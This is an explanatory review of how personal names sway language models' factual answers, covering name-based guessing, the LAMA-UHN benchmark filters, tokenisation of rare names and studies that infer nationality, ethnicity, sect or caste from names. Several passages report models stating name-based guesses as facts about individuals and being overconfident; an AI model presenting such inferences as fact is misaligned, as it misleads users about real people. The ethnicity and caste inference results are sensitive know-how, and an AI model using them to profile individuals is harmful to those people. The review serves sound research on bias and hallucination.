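# How personal names affect the factual answers of language models

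## Names, stored facts and guesses

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Many people ask such models about other people, for example what an actor's native language was or where a scientist studied. These questions nearly always contain a personal name or have one as the answer. Names suggest a person's country or language, usually their gender, and sometimes their generation. A model can therefore answer correctly about someone even if it has stored no facts about them, but it can also answer wrongly because the name suggests something untrue of that person.

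*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) tested BERT, an early and widely used language model from Google, on fill-in-the-blank sentences about people's native languages. For the French actor Jean Marais, BERT correctly answered "French". For Daniel Ceccaldi, another French actor, it answered "Italian". Ceccaldi came from Meaux, near Paris, and made his career in French film, but his surname is Italian and Corsican. BERT was also wrong about three other French-speaking actors, answering "Albanian" for Orane Demazis, "Spanish" for Sylvia Lopez and "English" for Annick Alane.

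Poerner and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a quiz contestant who gives the first two answers. The contestant seems well informed after correctly answering "French" for Jean Marais. The wrong answer "Italian" for the second actor makes the first answer look much less impressive, because Jean is a typical French name and someone who had never heard of Marais would have said French too. The contestant has scored 50% and may not have known anything about either actor. BERT may still have stored a fact about Marais, but the correct answer can't show whether it did, because a model without that fact would have given the same answer.

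Factual recall is answering from facts the model stored in training, without looking anything up, whereas a name-based guess relies on what the name suggests. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", either because it has stored the author's birthplace or because her name sounds Swedish. The paper calls name-based guesses "heuristics recall" and distinguishes them from plain guesswork, where the model names an arbitrary country and switches to another when the wording changes. It counts an answer as confident if it stays among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the question. A name-based guess can pass that test easily because the name is the same in every rewording, so a consistent answer is weak evidence of knowledge when the name suggests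 that answer.

### Why the same training produces both

A model processes text as tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. BERT splits "Jean Marais" into three tokens: "Jean", "Mara" and "is". In training, the model assigns a probability to every token that could fill a gap or come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual token slightly more probable. Repeating these adjustments stores facts in the parameters, because information about Jean Marais improves predictions about him. Information about people called Jean also improves predictions.

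Language models learn general patterns before facts about individuals. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on artificial biographies of invented people such as "James Frida Zhu", each with a birthplace, an employer and four other attributes. The models quickly learned how common each attribute value was overall. Their performance then stalled at the level of an ideal model that knew these statistics perfectly but knew no facts about anyone. This plateau lasted longer with more people, almost in proportion to their number, and the models learned which attributes belonged to whom only after it ended. In these biographies, no fact could be worked out from another, so a name gave no clue to a person's birthplace or other attributes. In ordinary text, many Swedish people have Swedish names, and a model would probably also learn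 that pattern well before it learns about individual minor actors.

A model also uses the name to retrieve stored facts. Zucchet and colleagues, summarising earlier work, describe roughly three steps. An early layer combines the tokens of the name into one internal representation at the name's last token. Later layers use that representation much like a key in a lookup table to retrieve attributes associated with it. A final step selects the attribute needed to answer the question. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) makes use of this dependence by replacing the names of people, places and events with placeholders before training, so that the model has no name to attach facts to. When the name is real, however, the key consists of parts, and a part such as "Jean" is shared by many people besides Jean Marais and has associations of its own.

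Those associations are easier to learn than the facts because they recur more often in the training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that facts without repeated support in the training text lead to unavoidable errors even if the text contains no mistakes, while recurring regularities such as grammar do not. An obscure actor's birthplace may appear only once, but the link between a kind of surname and a country recurs across many different people. In this respect the link is much closer to grammar, though it has more exceptions.

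A name's demographic signal is what it suggests about its bearer's nationality, language, ethnicity, gender or age. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) says that models can infer ethnicity from names using "world knowledge" they pick up from web pages, books and news, without a list of labelled names. It also notes that better models will still be limited by how much information a name contains about its bearer.

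The frequency signal comes from how often a name, or the person who bears it, appears in the training text. It can have a very large effect on recall. In *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), small models with roughly 170 to 430 million parameters gave the right answer for 15 to 19% of facts that occurred fewer than 1,024 times and for 77 to 84% of those that occurred at least that often. But frequency does not fully determine recall. *LMEnt* (2025) followed models through training and found that they forgot some facts that had appeared more than a thousand times and learned some that had appeared ten times or fewer.

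A name's rarity and its apparent foreignness are hard to separate in practice. A name from a country seldom discussed in English-language text is likely to be rare in that text, and it may also look distinctly foreign. If a model does badly with such names, either property could be the reason.

### Subject names, answer names and user names

The effect of a name's demographic signal depends on where the name appears. Ceccaldi is a subject name, meaning that the question is about the person who bears it. The signal from a subject name can suggest a right or wrong answer about native language, nationality or birthplace, because names can indicate these facts. It is of little help with the year in which an actor won a prize.

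An answer name is one that the model has to produce, as when someone asks who wrote a book. The question then contains no name from which the model could infer the answer, and the model may replace the right name with a more familiar or more expected one. Such questions are common in tests of factual recall. *NameBERT* (2026) found that 1,041 of the 4,326 short questions in SimpleQA, a benchmark (a standard test set), had a person's name as the answer. Comparisons of how well models recall names from different groups mostly concern answer names.

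A model can get a fact right when a name is in the question but wrong when the name is the answer. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give the example of a model that correctly answers that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fails when asked which band played its first gig there. In their tests, models did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer themselves, but not when they could pick it from a list.

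In the third position, the name belongs to the person asking the question. For most factual questions, this name should not affect the answer. The boiling point of water is the same for everyone, so if accuracy changes with the user's name, some users are getting worse service.

Names of bystanders in a question seem to have little effect. Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026), in *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, assume that names carry demographic, cultural and frequency signals that can influence a model independently of its factual knowledge. They wrote short scenes in English, such as a traveller having to fill in forms in a country's official language, and gave the traveller common English, Arabic, Japanese, Korean or Chinese names. Across nine models, accuracy typically stayed within about one percentage point. This result can't be carried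 over to the names of people a question is about, because a country's official language does not depend on who is visiting.

### What an accuracy score can hide

A simple formula shows how far guessing can distort a test. Let k be the share of the questions for which the model knows the fact and produces it, and let g be the chance that a name-based guess is right on the others. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)g

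Suppose a model has stored the answers to 40 of 100 questions about people's native languages (k = 0.4) and guesses the other 60. If the people's names suggest the right language, as Jean Marais's does, 70% of the guesses might be right (g = 0.7), which adds 42 correct answers and brings the score to 82%. For another 100 people, the model has also stored 40 answers, but the names mislead, as Ceccaldi's does, and only 5% of the guesses are right (g = 0.05). This adds three correct answers and brings the score to 43%. The scores differ by 39 points, although the model has stored the same number of answers for both groups.

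Two models can also get the same score when one knows far more than the other. A model that knows 70 of 100 answers (k = 0.7) and guesses right on 40% of the remaining 30 (g = 0.4) gets 70 + 12, which is again 82%. Accuracy is a single measurement that depends on two unknowns, k and g, so researchers cannot recover k from it alone. They have to constrain g in some other way, for example by deleting the questions whose names give the answer away, as Poerner and colleagues did to build a harder benchmark.

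The formula implies that names should matter least for the people the model knows most about. If it knows equally much about two groups, the gap between them is (1 − k) times the difference between their values of g, so the gap shrinks as k rises. For famous people k may be close to 1. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested three current models on public figures and found that they gave gender and age correctly more than 97% of the time for the figures they recognised, which was nearly all of them. If k were 0.97, the two sets of names in the example would produce a gap of about two points instead of 39. First names reveal gender more readily than anything else, so the high gender score is partly open to the doubt raised by the quiz contestant example. Age is better evidence, since a first name usually narrows it down to a generation at best.

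### When the stored fact loses

The formula oversimplifies by treating a fact as either stored in the model or absent, and by assuming that a stored fact always overrides a guess.

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, chosen to be hard to guess. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the passage leading up to the fact and had it complete the statement or answer a question about it. By this measure GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning first, the same models failed to recall 25 to 33% of the facts. The recall standard was strict, because a fact counted as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two of them reversed. A single direct question would be easier. Even so, k has to mean the share of facts that a model can retrieve for the question at hand, which may be well below the share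 it has stored. The shortfall is worst for obscure facts, which the models stored almost as often as popular ones, within a few percentage points, but often recalled at a rate more than 25 points lower. When the models could reason before answering, they recalled 40 to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not give directly.

A retrieval failure of this kind leaves room for the name. BERT may well have had something stored about Ceccaldi and still have answered "Italian". Suppose that the name-based guess displaces an available fact in a share d of cases. Accuracy is then

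accuracy = k(1 − d) + (1 − k + kd)g

This is the first formula with k(1 − d) in place of k. If d is a quarter, a model that has stored 40 answers in a hundred performs like one that has stored 30. It scores 79% with fitting names and 33.5% with misleading names, so the gap grows from 39 points to 45.5. An observer could not tell from the scores whether the model lacked the facts or had stored them but answered according to the names.

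Names can override a fact stated in the text a model is given. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, gave the summarising model BART a text about Jung Lee, a "well-known French writer who was born in Paris". The summary called Lee one of South Korea's best-known writers. They then changed only the names in Wikipedia biographies. With Asian names, 27% of BART's summaries gave the nationality associated with the new name instead of the one in the text. The rate was 13% for European names and below 4% for African names and names from the Americas. Memory of the real people behind the inserted names does not seem to explain this, because names from outside Wikipedia gave a similar pattern, with rates of 32% for Vietnam and 26% for China, against 4% for Germany and 2% for France. A second model, which copied more of its wording from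 the source, made the error much less often. *AdvSumm* (2025) later found the same errors in BART and reduced them with a different training method, although the rate rose slightly for a few pairs of countries.

For facts held in memory the evidence is less clear, and one careful experiment points the other way. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people and varied how strongly their surnames predicted attributes such as birth city, from not at all to almost perfectly. They trained models on part of this population and taught them to reply "I don't know" when asked about people they had not learned about. As the link grew stronger, the models refused less often when asked about unfamiliar people, and their answers increasingly followed the surname. Accuracy also fell on people the models had learned about, but almost none of these errors were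 false answers. The models were replying "I don't know" instead. In this setting, the surname link mainly made the models worse at separating people they had learned about from people they had not. Because the models were small and the data invented, the assumption that stored facts beat guesses is still a fair starting point for real models, but only a starting point.

The formula also leaves out refusals. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. If the model with k = 0.4 declined to answer half of the questions it would otherwise guess at, its score with fitting names would drop from 82% to 61%. With misleading names, its score would drop only from 43% to 41.5%, while its wrong answers would fall from 57% to 28.5% of all questions. An accuracy score doesn't reflect that reduction in wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*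 (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who guess on hard exam questions because a blank earns nothing. A name that suggests an answer adds to the incentive to guess.

### A good bet about many people, a false statement about one

A model can still reasonably link names with countries. Suppose that 70 of every 100 people with a certain surname speak Italian. A model that answers "Italian" for all of them with 70% confidence is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Its answers are useful for estimating how many people on a long list of names speak Italian. Ladhak and colleagues likewise accept that an association between names and nationalities may be harmless in itself, but they object when a summary presents a nationality inferred from a name as a fact about the person.

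The errors fall on the same 30 people each time, those whose families moved or who took a name by marriage or adoption. Every user who asks about a person like Ceccaldi gets a wrong answer. Only information about the person can correct it. More data about the surname would not help, and might make the model more certain of its mistake.

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. By that definition, BERT's answer of "Italian" for Ceccaldi is a hallucination but its answer of "French" for Marais is not, even if it arrived at both in the same way. A reader would have little basis for telling which answer was false. Zucchet and colleagues found that as their models began to learn about individuals, they also became overconfident about people they had never seen, though they stayed less confident about those people. Wang and colleagues found on SimpleQA that models, including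 GPT-5, were more confident in their answers, even wrong ones, when the entities in the question and answer often appeared together on Wikipedia. They measured this for all kinds of entities, not just personal names, but a surname and its usual country are a clear example of such a pairing. An answer of "probably Italian, going by the surname" would have given the same inference about Ceccaldi and shown the reader how little evidence was behind it.

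## What a model can infer from a name alone

In the accuracy formula, g is the chance that a name-based guess is right. Researchers can estimate it by giving a model only a name and asking for the bearer's country or ethnic group. Most researchers who run this test do so to help social scientists, who often have long lists of names and little other information about the people. The model's scores on the test are good estimates of g only if the people are obscure enough for the model to have stored nothing about them.

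### Countries

*NameBERT* tested three models on about 4,000 names of academic authors, with up to 50 names for each of 99 countries. GPT-5 picked the right country for 58.6% of the names, GPT-4o for 54.4% and Claude 3.5 for 46.5%. Random guessing would be right about 1% of the time. A model that had stored the countries of 40% of the people and guessed the rest as accurately as GPT-5 did here would score 75%.

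Many of the wrong answers were near misses. With the countries merged into 39 groups, GPT-5 was right for 75.3% of the names, and with 12 groups, for 79.1%. The same name often occurs in neighbouring countries. There are Andrey Ivanovs in both Russia and Ukraine, for example, and a model given only the name can't tell which country a particular one comes from. Its best guess is the country with more of them. If both countries are in the same group, either guess counts as correct.

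*NameBERT* attributes the low score on 99 countries mainly to such confusions, but they explain only about half of the errors. GPT-5 misclassified 41.4% of the names when choosing among 99 countries and 20.9% when choosing among 12 groups.

Some of the remaining errors may come from the labels. The names come from a database of publications that doesn't record nationality, so the researchers took the country from the end of each author's affiliation, as in "University of Oxford, UK". They left out authors with affiliations in more than one country, but a Chinese researcher who has published only from a British university is still labeled British. The name "Y. Wang" appears under 14 countries, and China accounts for only 56.5%. If a model answers "China" for a Y. Wang in Oxford, the answer is marked wrong, even though it is a sensible inference about family origin. Whether it should count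 as an error depends on the question, since it would be wrong if a user had asked where Wang works.

The researchers checked a sample of the labels by asking GPT-4o whether each name was plausible for its country. It accepted 84% overall, about 95% for East Asian countries and about 60% for African ones. This check is partly circular, because GPT-4o relies on the same kind of association that the test measures. The low rate for African countries could mean that the labels are poor or that GPT-4o is unreliable on African names.

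### Voters

*Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) uses better labels, because Florida and North Carolina record the race that voters report when they register. The study compares language models with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), the standard American method. BISG starts with census figures on the racial groups of people with a given surname, adjusts them for the racial make-up of the area where the person lives, and picks the most probable group.

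Dasanaike drew 10,000 voters each from Florida and North Carolina, with equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian people. Given a full name and a county, Gemini 3 Flash correctly classified 83.8% of the Florida voters, compared with 68.2% for BISG. In North Carolina, the figures were 83.5% and 68.9%. The paper's abstract compares 84.7% with 68.2%, but the 84.7% comes from a separate sample of 300 Florida voters, on which BISG scored 79.8%.

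Equal group sizes put BISG at a disadvantage because it does well with White voters and poorly with most minorities. On 1,000 local elected officials, about 65% of them White, Gemini beat BISG by only six points (90.4% against 84.5%).

BISG also ignores first names. Given only surname and county, the same information BISG uses, Gemini scored 76.0% in Florida, so the first name accounts for half of its 15.6-point lead. Gemini scored 82.8% with the full name alone, and adding the county helped little. Its lead over BISG was largest for Black voters, of whom Gemini identified 81.7% and BISG 48.8%. Dasanaike thinks this is probably because first and middle names carry information that surnames lack. The choice of model matters too, since GPT-4.1-mini had the same full names and identified only 48.9% of the Black voters.

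Most registered voters are private citizens, so these scores should be close to pure guessing. North Carolina publishes its voter file online, and a model could have been trained on it, but Florida releases its file only on request. Gemini did equally well in both states, which suggests that it wasn't relying on memorised records.

Outside the United States, g, the rate at which a model guesses correctly from a name alone, varied widely between groups. Dasanaike asked Gemini to assign 3,500 Lebanese voters to seven religious sects, with 500 voters from each. It correctly classified 97.4% of the Armenian Orthodox voters, whose names are very distinctive, but only 12.2% of the Roman Catholics, which is worse than choosing among the seven at random. A model that had stored 40% of the answers for each group and guessed the rest at these rates would score 98% for the Armenian Orthodox and 47%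 for the Roman Catholics.

The identification rate can also differ widely within a single group. When Gemini sorted Indian names into four official caste categories, it identified 97.3% of the Scheduled Caste landowners in the state of Bihar but only 48.0% of the Scheduled Caste village heads in Rajasthan. Surnames in Bihar such as Paswan and Chamar indicate a caste directly, while names in Rajasthan are less consistent.

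Gemini did best on 130 members of the Indian parliament who hold seats reserved for Scheduled Castes or Scheduled Tribes, putting 129 of them in the right category. This task was easier because it had two categories instead of four. Members of parliament are also public figures, so Gemini may have identified some of them individually.

### Famous people with similar names

In *Who Does This Name Remind You of?*, Inoshita (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini's knowledge of public figures to infer nationality from a name, somewhat as a person who meets the surname Tanaka might think of Japanese politicians called Tanaka. One prompt asks the model for up to four real, famous people with the same name or a very similar one, and a second asks for up to four athletes or entertainers. A program then picks the most common nationality across the two lists. For 17 to 18% of the names, the model listed nobody and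 guessed the nationality directly.

The method chose the correct nationality from 99 options for 81.7% of 7,534 names. In a separate comparison on the same test, removing both lists of famous people cut accuracy from 81.4% to 75.0%. Removing only one list lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, so the kind of famous person the model lists makes little difference.

A companion paper, *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (Inoshita, 2026), tested other ways of prompting GPT-4.1-mini on the same names. With a plain question, the model scored 75.9%. Telling it to analyse the name's sounds, suffixes and origin before answering lowered the score to 70.9%. The best of the direct prompts, which had the model review its first answer, raised it to 77.6%. Inoshita also trained conventional classifiers on about 60,000 labelled names. The best, which used only short sequences of letters, scored 48.1%.

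These results suggest that much of what a model infers about a person's demographics from their name comes from the many individuals in its training data, and less from spelling rules. If the model relied mainly on rules such as "-ovich is Slavic", stating those rules should have helped. *You are grounded!* (Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord, 2020) had already found that language models associate given names with particular famous people, and that swapping names could change a model's answers to questions about a text.

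Inoshita also found that GPT-4.1-mini picked the right one of 14 world regions for 75.1% of names, but when asked for a nationality instead, it gave one from the right region for 87.0%. This is further evidence that the model may rely on training text about individuals, which often calls someone Kenyan or Chilean but rarely describes them as coming from "Central America & Caribbean". A model that relied on general features of names should do better on the broader question. Another possible explanation is that the model grouped countries into regions differently from Inoshita.

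However, the test has a serious problem, because GPT-4.1-mini has very probably read about many of the people in it. Their names come from a dataset that, as *NameBERT* notes, was compiled from Wikipedia, so they are prominent enough to be mentioned there. For Santokh Singh Matharu, the direct method answered "Indian", which is what the name suggests, while the famous-people method correctly answered "Kenyan". It is hard to see how a list of people with similar names could produce that answer unless Matharu himself was on it. The direct method also took Natalie Cook for an American, while the famous-people method correctly identified her as Australian. Cook is an Olympic champion in beach volleyball, and the second prompt asks for athletes, so she may have been on the list too.

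In such cases the method elicits factual recall, and the name serves only to look the person up. In other cases the model guesses from the name itself, sometimes badly. It classified Guillermo Cerda, who is Mexican, as Chilean, and Riad Hammadou, who is Algerian, as French. Inoshita attributes errors of this kind to the influence of better-known people with similar names and other nationalities.

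The score of 81.7% therefore mixes recall and guessing in unknown proportions, and it can't be compared with scores on academics or voters. The list of nationalities also differs, treating English, Welsh and British as separate answers. Inoshita could have separated recall from guessing by removing every listed person whose full name matched the one in the question, or by testing the method on private citizens.

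### Why rare names come in pieces

Names that suggest different groups also differ in how often they occur, and this affects how a model processes them. A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, has a limited vocabulary. GPT-2's tokeniser builds its vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often, until the vocabulary is full. A frequent name ends up as a single token, but the tokeniser splits a rare name into several pieces, most of which also occur in unrelated words.

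In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) measured the consequences for 3,757 American first names. They assigned each name to the gender and the racial group most common among its bearers, which is a problematic simplification. They then counted how often each name appeared in the training text of BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet, or in the closest available copy of it. The table gives their figures for Wikipedia, which made up much of BERT's training text, and for BERT's tokeniser.

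| First names typical of | Median occurrences in Wikipedia | Names that are one token in BERT |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 28,455 | 61.9% |
| Black men | 21,857 | 56.3% |
| Asian men | 10,102 | 33.1% |
| Hispanic men | 8,384 | 32.9% |
| White women | 5,968 | 30.8% |
| Asian women | 5,660 | 21.8% |
| Hispanic women | 3,372 | 12.2% |
| Black women | 1,566 | 8.1% |

The two columns rank the eight groups in the same order. Across individual names, the rank correlation between a name's frequency and whether it is a single token was 0.835 for BERT and between 0.63 and 0.79 for the other models (1 would be a perfect match). Wolfe and Caliskan don't explain one exception in GPT-2. By their figures, 54.1% of Black women's names are single tokens in that model, slightly more than the 53.5% of White men's names, although Black women's names are also much rarer in its training text.

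Simple comparisons between ethnic groups are hard to interpret. If a model answers questions less well when they contain a typical Black woman's name than when they contain a typical White man's name, it may have learned a stereotype, the name may be too rare in the training data for the model to learn much about it, or the model may process names less well when they are split into several tokens.

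Wolfe and Caliskan also put every name into the same 1,000 sentences from Reddit and measured how much the models' internal representation of it changed from one sentence to the next. Representations of rare names changed less in all four models, with rank correlations between frequency and sameness from −0.52 to −0.76. They concluded that the models had overfitted, learning rare names too closely from the few sentences that contained them. That conclusion depended on a second measurement, of how far a representation moves from its starting point as it passes through the model's layers. Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reported a bug in the code for that measurement. With the bug corrected, the measurement did not correlate significantly with frequency. The finding that representations of rare names change less with context still stands, but the case for overfitting is now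 much weaker.

The relationship between a name's rarity and stereotyping also varied between models. BERT associated rarer minority names more closely with unpleasant words (a correlation of 0.49 between frequency and pleasantness). The same correlation was close to zero in GPT-2 and T5, and slightly negative in XLNet.

### Separating the group from the number of tokens

In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) tried to separate these influences. They sorted 686 first names by race, gender and number of tokens in BERT, with at most 30 names in each combination. They could then compare, for example, Black and White women's names that were all single tokens.

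Researchers put the names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, where the name should make no difference to the answer. For each name, they recorded how often the model chose a wrong answer when that answer contained a particular word. With "Nichelle" in the question, BERT chose wrong answers containing "violent" in 183 of 5,457 cases, about 3%. They repeated this for 736 words, which gave each name a profile of 736 rates.

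An and Rudinger then tested whether the profiles alone could show which group a name belonged to. They averaged three profiles from each of two groups and assigned every name to the group with the nearer average. If BERT treated the groups alike, about half of these assignments would be correct. For most pairs of groups, almost all of them were. The method perfectly separated single-token Black women's names from single-token White women's names, and it also separated names of the same race and gender that had different numbers of tokens, so neither the number of tokens nor demographics can be the whole explanation. One of the few exceptions was single-token names of Asian men and Asian women, which the method couldn't tell apart.

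The perfect scores show that BERT consistently treated the groups differently, but the difference could be very small. An and Rudinger matched the names by number of tokens but not by frequency. Among single-token names, those typical of Black women may be rarer than those typical of White women, so part of the apparent effect of race could be an effect of rarity. The results were weaker for GPT-2 and for RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. Both split names into tokens differently from BERT. For example, "Nancy" is a single token in BERT but becomes "N" and "ancy" in the other two.

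Jeoung, Diesner and Kilicoglu (2023), in *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models*, used the same collection of questions but tested whether names affect accuracy. They compared the 200 most frequent and the 200 least frequent first names in American birth records, changing only the name and pronouns in each question. After training on this kind of question, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 had practically the same accuracy with common and rare names. The gender of the name made no significant difference.

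Jeoung and colleagues measured how often two names from the same list led to the same answer. This agreement was slightly lower for rare names in all three models, by 0.012 to 0.022 on their relative measure, or about 1 to 2%. Some of that difference may be unrelated to how models treat people, because the rare names included Leuven and Navajo, which would mostly refer in training text to a Belgian city and a Native American people.

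The two studies are compatible, because names can influence which wrong answers a model tends to choose without noticeably changing how often it is right. The result of Jeoung and colleagues is more relevant to factual questions, where accuracy is what matters. It is only partly reassuring, because the text of their questions contained everything the model needed. To answer a question about a real person's birthplace, the model must use the name to retrieve a fact, and a rare name split into several tokens could matter much more there.

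### A newer test with two names to choose from

Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, found no effect of token count in more recent models. They gave small open models a sentence with a gap, such as one about someone who had just celebrated a 45th birthday, and asked which of two first names fitted better. Across 300,000 answers, the models tended to choose names that were more popular and more typical of women, and most of them also tended to choose older names. The names they chose most often had about as many tokens as the average name.

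This is weak evidence that token count no longer matters. Bhetwal and colleagues based this conclusion on a graph and left token count out of their statistical analysis, so they did not estimate its effect with popularity held fixed. They also drew the names from the 500 most popular of the 1980s and the 2010s. Few of these are likely to be rare enough to split into many tokens, so an effect of token count would be hard to see.

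The paper also leaves unclear which models it tested. One table lists Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion, while the results table lists Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and Gemma 2 with 9 billion. The abstract refers to six models, but each table lists five.

When the models had to choose between two names, the odds of choosing the one listed first were between 2.5 and 22 times the odds of choosing the second, depending on the model. The researchers randomised the order, so this doesn't favour any group of names, but it suggests that the names themselves often had little influence on the choice. The test also doesn't show whether a name affects the accuracy of a model's answers. A model could always pick "Jennifer" over "Harper" for a 45th birthday, which would be a reasonable guess about age, and still answer questions about people with either name equally well.

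## Fact questions with helpful names removed or replaced

If a model can often infer a person's country from their name, part of its score on ordinary fact questions will come from such inferences. Researchers have tried to measure that part by removing questions whose names give away the answer, or by changing only the names. The first large experiments of this kind used BERT, a 2018 model with just over 100 million parameters. Its scores are now outdated, but researchers testing current models face the same methodological problems.

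### The LAMA benchmark

In 2019, Petroni and colleagues published LAMA (short for "language model analysis"), a set of fill-in-the-blank statements for testing what a language model learned in training. Its largest part, T-REx, has 34,017 statements by the count in *BERTnesia* (Wallat, Singh and Anand, 2020) and covers 41 relations, such as native language, place of birth and manufacturer. Another part, Google-RE, has 5,528 statements about people's birthplaces, birth dates and places of death. Poerner and colleagues left the rest of LAMA out of their study: common-sense statements and a few hundred facts from a reading test.

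LAMA records each fact as a subject, a relation and an answer, for example Jean Marais, native language, French. Each relation has one template that turns its facts into statements with a gap for the answer ("The native language of Jean Marais is ..."). The model ranks about 21,000 words as candidates for the gap and gets the point only if the correct word comes first. Every correct answer is a single token, so "New York" can't be an answer. The overall score is the mean of the scores on the 44 relations, so each relation counts equally however many questions it has.

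BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, scored 29.2%, and BERT-large scored 30.6%. Petroni and colleagues considered BERT's results comparable to those of a database that software had extracted from text, and suggested that language models might eventually replace such databases. Poerner and colleagues suspected that many of the correct answers were guesses from names, and used two filters to make a harder version of LAMA called LAMA-UHN, where UHN stands for "unhelpful names".

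### Two filters

The string filter deletes a question if the answer is part of the subject's name. For example, a model can say that Fiat makes the Fiat Multipla without knowing anything about cars. The filter deleted 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. BERT-base's score on manufacturers fell from 85.6% to 31.4%, and its overall score fell from 29.2% to 22.3%. Hardly any of the deleted questions were about people. The filter deleted only two of the 977 questions about people's native languages.

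The person-name filter applies to seven relations about people's languages, nationalities, birthplaces and places of death. It splits the person's name at the spaces and has BERT complete a sentence about each part, such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: ...". For nationalities and places, the missing word is a country or a city. The filter deletes the question if the correct answer is among BERT's top three for any part of the name. For example, it deleted a question about Tommy Nilsson's native language because BERT ranked Swedish first for "Nilsson", although Swedish was not in its top three for "Tommy". The filter deleted 58% of the questions about native language, 56% of those about nationality and 63% of those about the language a person used.

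After both filters, BERT-base scored 20.2% and BERT-large 23.0%. The person-name filter accounts for only 2.1 points of BERT-base's fall because the overall score averages 44 relations and the filter affects only seven. On those seven, BERT-base's mean score fell from 30.6% to 17.3%.

Even that average understates the effect, because one of the seven scores could not fall. BERT-base answered no nationality questions correctly with or without the filter, probably because of the template. For "Harumi Inoue is a ... citizen", the correct answer in LAMA is "Japan", but English requires "Japanese".

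### Entity vectors in place of names

Poerner and colleagues also tested a remedy that uses entity vectors. BERT first converts every token into a vector, a long list of numbers, so everybody called Jean shares the vector for "Jean". An entity vector represents one particular person, place or thing, whatever its name.

The entity vectors came from Wikipedia2Vec, a program that learns vectors for words and Wikipedia pages. It adjusts each page's vector to help predict the words that accompany the page and the other pages it links to. Jean Marais's vector should therefore reflect French films and the people who made them, even though the name "Jean" is not specific to him.

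BERT can't use these vectors directly, because its own vectors follow a different numbering. The researchers looked for a matrix W that converts one system into the other as accurately as possible for ordinary words, by minimising

Σ ‖W·v(x) − b(x)‖²

where the sum runs over all words x that both systems contain, v(x) is the word's vector in Wikipedia2Vec and b(x) is its vector in BERT. They then applied W to the vectors of 2.7 million Wikipedia pages and gave BERT the results as if they were tokens. BERT itself stayed exactly as it was.

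With an entity vector in place of the name, BERT-base scored 29.1% on the original LAMA questions, almost the same as with names. It scored 29.2% after the string filter and 28.2% after both filters, so it lost about one point, while ordinary BERT lost nine. The two models did well on different kinds of questions. BERT with entity vectors couldn't use the word "Fiat" in a car's name, and it got only 41.6% of the manufacturers right, against 85.6% for ordinary BERT. On native languages, it got 85.8% right, against 72.2% for ordinary BERT. When Poerner and colleagues gave BERT both the vector and the name, it scored 36.2% on the original questions and 31.1% on the filtered ones.

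The table shows how the person-name filter changed the number of questions and the scores (in percent). All figures are for BERT-base after the string filter had already run.

| Relation | Questions | With names | With entity vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native language | 975 → 415 | 72.1 → 45.8 | 85.7 → 81.9 |
| Language used | 969 → 361 | 65.0 → 37.7 | 54.0 → 42.9 |
| Place of death (T-REx) | 944 → 656 | 28.2 → 15.5 | 29.9 → 21.5 |
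| Place of birth (T-REx) | 933 → 728 | 20.6 → 9.8 | 26.5 → 20.3 |
| Place of birth (Google-RE) | 2,934 → 2,451 | 14.9 → 5.9 | 16.2 → 9.4 |
| Place of death (Google-RE) | 766 → 655 | 13.1 → 6.6 | 12.8 → 7.5 |
| Nationality | 945 → 423 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

The last column shows that the mean score of BERT with entity vectors on the seven relations fell by six points, from 32.2% to 26.2%, even though its input mostly left out the names. The most likely reason is that the deleted questions were easier in general. BERT's top three answers for a name will tend to include widely spoken languages and large cities, and any model gets those right more often. The vector may also retain some information about the name, because the words of the name accompany the page in Wikipedia. If easier questions explain the whole six-point drop, helpful names account for about seven of the 13 points that ordinary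 BERT lost on these relations. This estimate is rough, but it is probably closer to the truth than either two or 13.

Zhen, Shang and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* that entity vectors must be retrained whenever the underlying knowledge base changes. Wikipedia2Vec also skips most pages with fewer than five links, and about 6% of the LAMA questions had no vector, so BERT used the name instead. Entity vectors are therefore unavailable for people without a well-linked Wikipedia page, who are the people a model is most likely to guess about.

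### What the person-name filter gets wrong

The filter deletes every question whose name suggests the right answer, including those that BERT could have answered from memory. Based on the published scores, BERT-base answered about 703 of the 975 native-language questions correctly before the filter and about 190 of the 415 that remained after it, so it had answered about 513 of the 560 deleted questions correctly, or 92%.

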